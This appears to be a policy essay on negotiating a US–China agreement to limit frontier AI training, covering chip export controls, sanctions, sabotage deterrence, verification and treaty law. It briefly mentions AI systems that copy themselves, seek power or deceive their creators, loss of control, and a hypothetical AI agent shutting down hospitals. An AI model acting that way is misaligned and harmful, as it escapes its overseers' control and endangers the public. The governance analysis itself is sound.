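*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a reward of this kind. In the paper's model, the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology, and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side keeps benefiting only while it complies. When being first is very valuable, however, the pact works only for leads of certain sizes. For AI, the United States might share medical models or safety methods, or let China buy more chips for uses that inspectors can monitor.

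Chip controls could therefore help secure an agreement if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for limits on AI. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, the controls encourage it to build its own chips and give it no reason to accept inspectors.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed largely over who should give up what first. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, American officials proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to making bomb-grade material, and inspect the rest.

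Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

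Each sequence would have left one side exposed. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check what Soviet scientists were doing. A UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

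A better schedule might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably did not intend to stop while he was behind. Even so, Washington and Beijing could easily have the same argument about AI. American officials would want inspectors inside Chinese data centres before they relaxed chip controls, and Chinese officials would want the chips before they let inspectors in.

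The United States can now deliver chips to China in batches, each one after China has opened more sites to inspection, so neither side would have to risk much at any one step. Baruch lacked this advantage because the Americans could not hand over their knowledge of bomb-making a little at a time and stop if the Soviets cheated.

### Chip supply and the November controls

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued rules meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, which earlier controls had allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rules can also apply to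 chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of capacity, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly half a percent of the estimate for Grok 4. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list.

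The rule could have a large effect on China. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). How much China loses will depend on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

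An agreement would also be easier to enforce with rented chips than with sold ones. If the United States sold China a million chips and then caught it cheating, the chips would keep working for years, but if Chinese companies rented them in Malaysia, the owner could switch them off the same day. An agreement might therefore restore access to rented chips first, provided inspectors can examine the data centres. China would dislike depending on a supply that Washington could cut off, and would want protection against false accusations.

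The November rule's stated purpose is to close a gap in existing controls. It isn't an offer of this kind, because it isn't tied to how safely Chinese companies develop AI. But Bessent's Treasury Department, which leads the AI talks with China, also helped write the rule. If Trump decided to trade chips for limits, the department could handle both.

The leverage may not last. Trivium China's *Doing Their Own Work Well* reports that in late 2025 Chinese authorities told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects, and ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips. Local governments also cut some data centres' electricity bills by up to half, partly because Chinese chips use more power. The day after the November announcement, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker,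 rose by as much as 9%. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese developers now and help Chinese chipmakers later.

### Trade terms and sanctions

China has leverage of its own. It supplies most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. When it restricted exports in 2025, suppliers to American carmakers ran short of them within weeks, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. In April 2026 the Chinese government also gave itself the power to expel foreigners and seize their assets if it decides they have discriminated against Chinese supply chains.

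The two governments have relied on a tacit bargain in which Washington holds back new technology restrictions and Beijing keeps critical minerals flowing. The November rule on AI chips strained that bargain. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The formal trade truce is due to expire in January. Xi still welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls.

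An AI agreement could build on this balance, since each country can hurt the other's economy. In the small model, suppose sanctions take another 5 points from a country that inspectors catch cheating. At p = 0.2, the chance of detection needed to make honesty the better choice then falls from 40% to 20%. Strong sanctions can partly make up for weak inspections.

Penalties for breaking an AI agreement work less well when governments also use them for other purposes. If Washington restricts chips over a trade dispute one month and over an AI violation the next, Beijing cannot easily tell what it must do to get them back. The agreement would have to reserve certain penalties for AI violations and specify what would end them. Trump and Xi might resist that, since both like being able to use economic penalties in any dispute.

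Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and may come too late. If a cheating government expected superintelligence to give it overwhelming military and economic power within months, it might accept losing a year of trade. Penalties are more likely to deter a company or ministry that is stretching the rules than a leader determined to gain that kind of power.

### Resuming if the other side cheats

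The simplest response to cheating is to stop complying. Each country could resume training if inspectors found that the other had done so, just as Kennedy's 1963 promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere applied only as long as other countries also refrained. Neither government would need a court ruling or a vote at the United Nations.

The threat to resume AI development deters cheating only if the honest country can restart quickly. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the American military insisted on staying ready to resume the nuclear tests it banned. For AI, this would mean keeping engineers, chips and power supplies available throughout the pause, which is expensive and would also make it easier for a country to break the agreement.

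Resumption also protects the United States more than China. With a lead of four to seven months, the United States might discover a Chinese violation a few months late and still be ahead. If the United States cheated, China would resume even further behind than it started. So China would have reason to ask for an additional penalty, such as guaranteed chip deliveries if the United States left the agreement.

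If leaders become very frightened of AI, their threats to resume racing could become hard to believe. In the small model, if one country racing brings a 40% risk of disaster, a second country does better by staying out, even while its rival races, once its joining would raise that risk above 65%. It might then prefer to stop its rival by force.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of force is the most realistic restraint. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that each great power would sabotage a rival's AI project that seemed about to achieve complete dominance, and that governments would avoid such projects because they knew this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),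 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name fully automated AI research as the activity most worth deterring. To deter it, governments would start with spying and cyberattacks, and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that AI companies' security is lax and that their supply chains are fragile. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and to add inspections over time. They think states would not accept a voluntary halt unless those states could detect and stop violations.

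AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. American spies might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project. They might also miss a better training method, as American officials apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A government that feared an imminent attack on its data centres might strike first.

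Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without their proposal. They also expect that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. That is a fair answer to people who think the alternative is a calm race, but a less convincing case against a negotiated pause, under which neither side would have a superintelligence project to attack.

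Better information wouldn't necessarily prevent attacks either. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that a country that could clearly see it was losing the race would probably attack the leader's AI programme before it was too late. So while inspections might make an agreement safer, they might also make a race without limits more dangerous.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a government expects to lose its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, it may as well try to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still force the government to spend money on protection and push it towards less risky methods. Both points can be true, since the threat might slow a determined government without stopping it.

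Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence by sabotage works only if the important governments already believe in it. A government that doesn't know a training run could provoke an attack may go ahead with the run and treat the attack as an act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but still count that risk as a serious drawback of threatening sabotage.

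Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is discouraging because the strikes on Iran left inspectors mostly shut out. After an attack on a data centre, a government could also scatter its remaining chips, and copies of the model's weights might survive elsewhere.

Other RAND researchers would try to make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that it doesn't have to join an all-out race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience shrinks the winner's advantage, which makes a joint pause easier in the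 Leuven model. Better-defended computer networks and nuclear forces would be useful even without an agreement.

### What middle powers can add

Several smaller countries control parts of the chip supply chain that both superpowers need. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, Taiwan has TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory. If these countries joined an agreement, a country that cheated would find it harder to replace the chips it lost. Their cooperation would matter less against a country that could make all its own chipmaking equipment, as China is trying to do.

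Countries that host data centres could help with inspection. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors would need these records. Malaysia could offer them to both superpowers and ask for reliable access to chips or a say in the rules in return. Washington currently relies more on pressure, and has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its controls.

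Middle powers can also weaken one side's leverage over the other. When Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan on 17 November, he promoted deals to make their countries less dependent on a single supplier of critical minerals, presumably China. If those deals succeed, China will have less power to punish the United States for leaving an AI agreement.

Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain if middle powers joined the AI race. A pause agreed by the United States and China would also achieve little if their companies could move the same work to the Gulf or Singapore. Smaller governments could agree not to host that work in exchange for access to the benefits of existing AI.

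The Dutch and South Korean governments could in principle promise to suspend supplies to whichever superpower the inspectors caught cheating. Unlike American chip controls, this could punish the United States as well as China. Beijing would probably doubt the promise, since both countries depend on American military protection and their chip industries use American technology. It might find the promise more believable if the two governments paid the money for China's next chip deliveries into an account outside Washington's control, to be released to China if the United States left the agreement.

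## How would the negotiation be run, from first contact to ratification?

If Trump and Xi decided they wanted a limit on AI, their staffs would still have to work out what they could measure, decide what to offer, write the text and win approval at home. American and Russian negotiators finished a nuclear treaty in about eleven months, but they were updating an older one. Governments starting from scratch have usually needed two to seven years.

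### Scientists talk first

In unofficial meetings, which diplomats call "Track Two", private citizens can discuss subjects that officials can't yet discuss themselves. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes how Sarah Beran, a White House official, used such meetings after China suspended military talks with the United States in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. Beran floated ideas about who might attend new talks and what they might cover, then took the ideas into official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, says years of similar meetings made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons possible. He took part in them, so he may overrate their influence.

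The best-known dialogue series on frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which leading Chinese and Western computer scientists started in October 2023. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares it with Pugwash, the Cold War conferences at which Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons. In Beijing in 2024, the participants proposed banning AI systems that could copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

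The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the final statement. The scientists warned that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write those thresholds into "a legal compact". They mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks to come.

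That narrower agenda is close to what experienced negotiators consider possible. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, polled two groups on twelve subjects for official talks. Veterans of US–China negotiations thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. People active in Track Two were more optimistic about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, biological weapons and the misuse of AI by non-state groups also ranked near the top. Limits that slow either country's developers would be much harder to start with.

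### Envoys and a private channel

Scientists can't make promises for their governments, so the next step is contact between people the leaders trust. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used private meetings with the Soviet ambassador to break a deadlock in the SALT talks in May 1971. The official American delegation learned of the deal shortly before the public did, and Kissinger had left it unclear whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines. An envoy can move faster than a delegation but needs advice from a technical expert.

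Bessent and He Lifeng could be the envoys for AI, since they already meet regularly. They would need a firm understanding that their channel will stay open when other contacts stop. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line and the Chinese army did not connect the call.

### What can both sides measure?

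A joint technical group would then work out which limits the two countries could check, and how accurately. The 1958 Conference of Experts did this for nuclear tests, but a joint experiment in 1988 may be a better model. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. They didn't ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how well anyone could measure an explosion from a distance. In the 1988 experiment, each country's scientists took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new checking rules, and the US Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

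In an AI version, each country could run a mixture of training and ordinary work at one of its own data centres while the other tried to tell them apart with power meters. The developers could train a model whose details were already public, so they would reveal few secrets. The experiment would replace simulated error rates with measured ones, but politicians would still have to decide what error rate they could accept.

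### Who speaks for each government?

Meanwhile, ministries in each capital would agree on a mandate setting out what the negotiators should ask for, the least they may accept and what they must not give away. In Washington, agencies might first argue about who is in charge. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives the Secretary of State primary responsibility for arms control negotiations, but the Treasury leads the AI talks. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, and the Pentagon and the NSA would want to protect their own systems.

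China's Commerce Ministry has a similar problem, because it cannot commit the army or the Ministry of State Security to anything. In both countries, only the leader can settle disputes between departments. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the SI Dialogue began at Trump's direction, which should help him get other departments to cooperate.

The mandate must also specify whether negotiators may discuss chip controls. Kimmel would leave chip controls to the existing economic talks and negotiate safety separately. This would protect the technical work from a trade dispute, but access to chips is probably the most valuable thing Washington can offer in exchange for inspections. The two governments could keep the subjects separate while they are only exchanging information, then combine them when they begin to bargain over limits.

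### From a summit to a signed text

Leaders are most useful for settling the few large questions that their officials can't. In Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Their governments then took four and a half years to turn this into SALT II, partly because they disagreed about cruise missiles and whether a particular Soviet bomber counted toward the limit.

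An AI agreement would contain similar traps. An H100 chip does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If the text did not specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation or half of one, two governments could honestly disagree by a factor of two about the size of a training run.

Translation can hide larger disagreements. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security". Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may partly mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Kimmel also recalls a 2015 US–China agreement against hacking to steal business secrets, which covered only theft intended to help companies compete. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

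Negotiators usually put the main promises in a short treaty and the details in annexes, which officials can update more easily. A standing body would meet several times a year to hear complaints and revise the annexes. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, which protects the ozone layer, members who fail to reach consensus can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change then binds every member without a new round of ratification.

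With only two members, each would have a veto, so the rule that applies when they disagree would be very important. If the agreement fixed a ceiling on training compute until both governments voted to change it, the one that benefited from better training methods could refuse to lower it. The agreement could instead halve the ceiling every year unless both voted to keep it. The government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the other.

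### Choosing a legal form

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) describes the forms an American promise to another government can take. The form affects how quickly a president can act and how securely the promise binds the next president.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Time after signature | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Seven weeks for the 1963 test ban, over eight months for New START, never for SALT II | By giving the notice the treaty requires. Presidents have done this alone, but the law is unsettled |
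| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Four months for the SALT I freeze | In whatever way the approving law allows |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | None | Alone, after any notice it requires |
| Political commitment | The president | None | Alone, at any time |

If every member of the new Senate voted and all the Democrats supported the agreement, Trump would need eleven Republican senators to approve it as a treaty. He would need only four to pass it through both houses like any other bill, though it would also need a majority in the House.

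Another advantage of approval by both houses is that Congress could pass an agreement and its domestic rules together. Mulligan explains that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A limit on AI training would almost certainly need such a law, to set penalties and pay inspectors. With a treaty, a president who had won over 67 senators would then have to start again in the House.

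More than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements of some kind, but a president would struggle to limit AI training through one that rested only on his own authority. Courts have held that federal law overrides such an agreement on subjects that belong to Congress, which include foreign commerce. The U.S. Code also requires a treaty or new legislation for any action that would oblige the country to limit its "armaments" in a militarily significant way. This rule would probably cover a binding limit on military AI. A president could argue that it doesn't cover a cap on commercial training, though his opponents would point out that the same models can plan cyberattacks.

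An agreement approved by both houses would avoid that dispute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996) concluded that Congress could even authorise a president to make substantial changes to an arms control treaty in this way.

None of these forms can guarantee that a later president will stay in the agreement. Congress could make leaving harder by writing conditions for withdrawal into the law that approves it. In 2023 it prohibited presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, although a court might not enforce that. An American president would probably be best served by a quick political commitment on testing or incident reports, followed by an agreement on training that both houses approve.

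China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets every two months. The committee would be very unlikely to reject a treaty Xi had negotiated. Ratification can still be slow, though. China and the United States each took more than four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The British government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Parliament doesn't have to vote, but the House of Commons can keep blocking ratification. Ministers would also need legislation to punish companies that break the limits.

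### Two powers first, or many?

Negotiations could begin between the United States and China, because their governments have power over most frontier developers and two delegations can agree on a text more easily than 50 can. Other countries could join later, as they did with the 1963 test ban, but they might demand changes first. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments spent the next ten months negotiating amendments, including a duty on the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

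Adding one unwilling country at the start can stop talks. In 2020 the Trump administration sought a short extension of New START while promoting a wider treaty including China. The extension talks produced no agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

At the United Nations, the main difficulty is that members want different things. The UN's Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first meeting of all members specifically on governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.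 A treaty negotiated there would probably have to offer poorer countries access to AI in return for limits. The larger meetings could still help recruit countries that host data centres or make chips.

Burnham wants to build something like a "coalition of the willing" for his Manchester Compact, according to enikos.gr, a Greek outlet that summarised Politico's reporting. British officials hope to agree on technical standards first and leave formal regulation for later. The G20 leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, usually settle the outline of a summit agreement between December and March. That leaves Burnham only a few months to explain what he wants, and a member of his party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what that was. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

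### What should the companies do?

Governments can't negotiate sensibly about AI without the companies, because the companies own the data centres and understand the models best. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* says that developers usually notice serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. It recommends a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would decide which capabilities need limits.

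Companies have already taken part in early contacts. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to a Financial Times story reposted as TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so most of the people building China's leading models at the time were absent. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a Chinese state research academy also took part in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*.

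In the next stage, AI companies could help negotiators as chemical companies did in the years before governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Chemical companies advised on the treaty's inspection rules and allowed practice inspections at their plants. AI companies could do the same with power meters and secure facilities, and could also tell negotiators which definitions would be easy to evade.

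AI companies should not decide the limits, because each would gain from rules that suited its own methods. Kimmel proposes inviting public comments before talks, which would let academics and smaller companies challenge the leading developers' advice. Governments could then keep company engineers on call during the negotiations while officials made the decisions. The engineers would need clear rules about what they could disclose, since a briefing detailed enough to persuade Chinese inspectors might also help Chinese competitors.

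### Years of talks, months between models

If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can finish alone kept doubling every five months, roughly the pace the AI Security Institute measured in February, models could finish much longer tasks by the end of a typical arms negotiation than at its start.

| Agreement | Talks | Time to signature | Doublings, at one every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
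| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 to August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 11 |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 6 |
| SALT II | November 1972 to June 1979 | 6 years 7 months | 16 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987 | 6 years, with a long break | 14 |
| Iran deal | March 2013 to July 2015 | 2 years 4 months | 6 |
| New START | May 2009 to April 2010 | 11 months | 2 |

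The length of task AI can complete probably won't keep doubling smoothly 16 times, but even two doublings would make negotiation harder. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in about seven months. An AI agreement might optimistically take 13 months, with three for the technical group, six for the drafters and four for Congress. If task length doubled every five months, it would grow about sixfold in that time (2^(13/5) ≈ 6).

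A temporary freeze would give negotiators more time. In November 2013, Iran and six other governments agreed to freeze much of Iran's disputed nuclear work for six months, and they extended the freeze until they finished the full deal. For AI, both countries could stop their largest training runs for six months while continuing to serve customers. If both complied, the American lead would stay roughly the same, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability would not preserve it.

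A freeze can also remove the pressure to finish negotiating. Kimmel reports that American critics worry China uses long negotiations to preserve arrangements it likes. American companies might likewise want to prolong a freeze that protected their lead. A fixed expiry date would help, as long as leaders extended the freeze only when negotiators had met agreed targets, such as completing the joint experiment. The freeze would also have to start with loose limits, because inspectors would not yet have good tools.

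### Should governments wait for a crisis?

Some researchers think that all this work will achieve nothing until there is a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London institute Chatham House, argues that binding coordination is close to impossible under present conditions. Washington and Beijing put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to AI more than they want rules, and regulators depend on companies for information. The paper argues that better-designed summits can't solve this but a crisis might, because leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block them, and the harm from doing nothing would be obvious.

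The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now for a crisis. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements with the main duties already drafted and separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit the event. Governments drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, years before they adopted them as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The two governments could draft an AI freeze in advance, list the sites that inspectors would visit first, and name the officials who would call each other. They could agree in advance on what would trigger the plan, perhaps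 an AI agent that shut down hospitals in more than one country.

Waiting for a crisis before starting to talk would be a poor strategy. People might not be able to recover from a severe loss of control, and even a smaller disaster could set governments against each other. After COVID-19, disputes about the virus's origin made cooperation harder. If a power grid failed during a tense week over Taiwan, Chinese and American officials might each suspect an attack and miss the chance to investigate together. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that governments should already be in the habit of talking when a crisis comes.

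The historical argument is also weaker than it first appears. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol after scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer, but before it caused a great disaster. The INF Treaty didn't follow a catastrophe either. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* earlier described a choice between waiting for a crisis and changing the incentives of companies and governments. Trump and Xi have already started a dialogue after incidents far smaller than Chernobyl, though they have not yet limited anything. Officials could use their dialogue to begin the joint experiment and write the emergency draft without asking either leader to accept a limit first.
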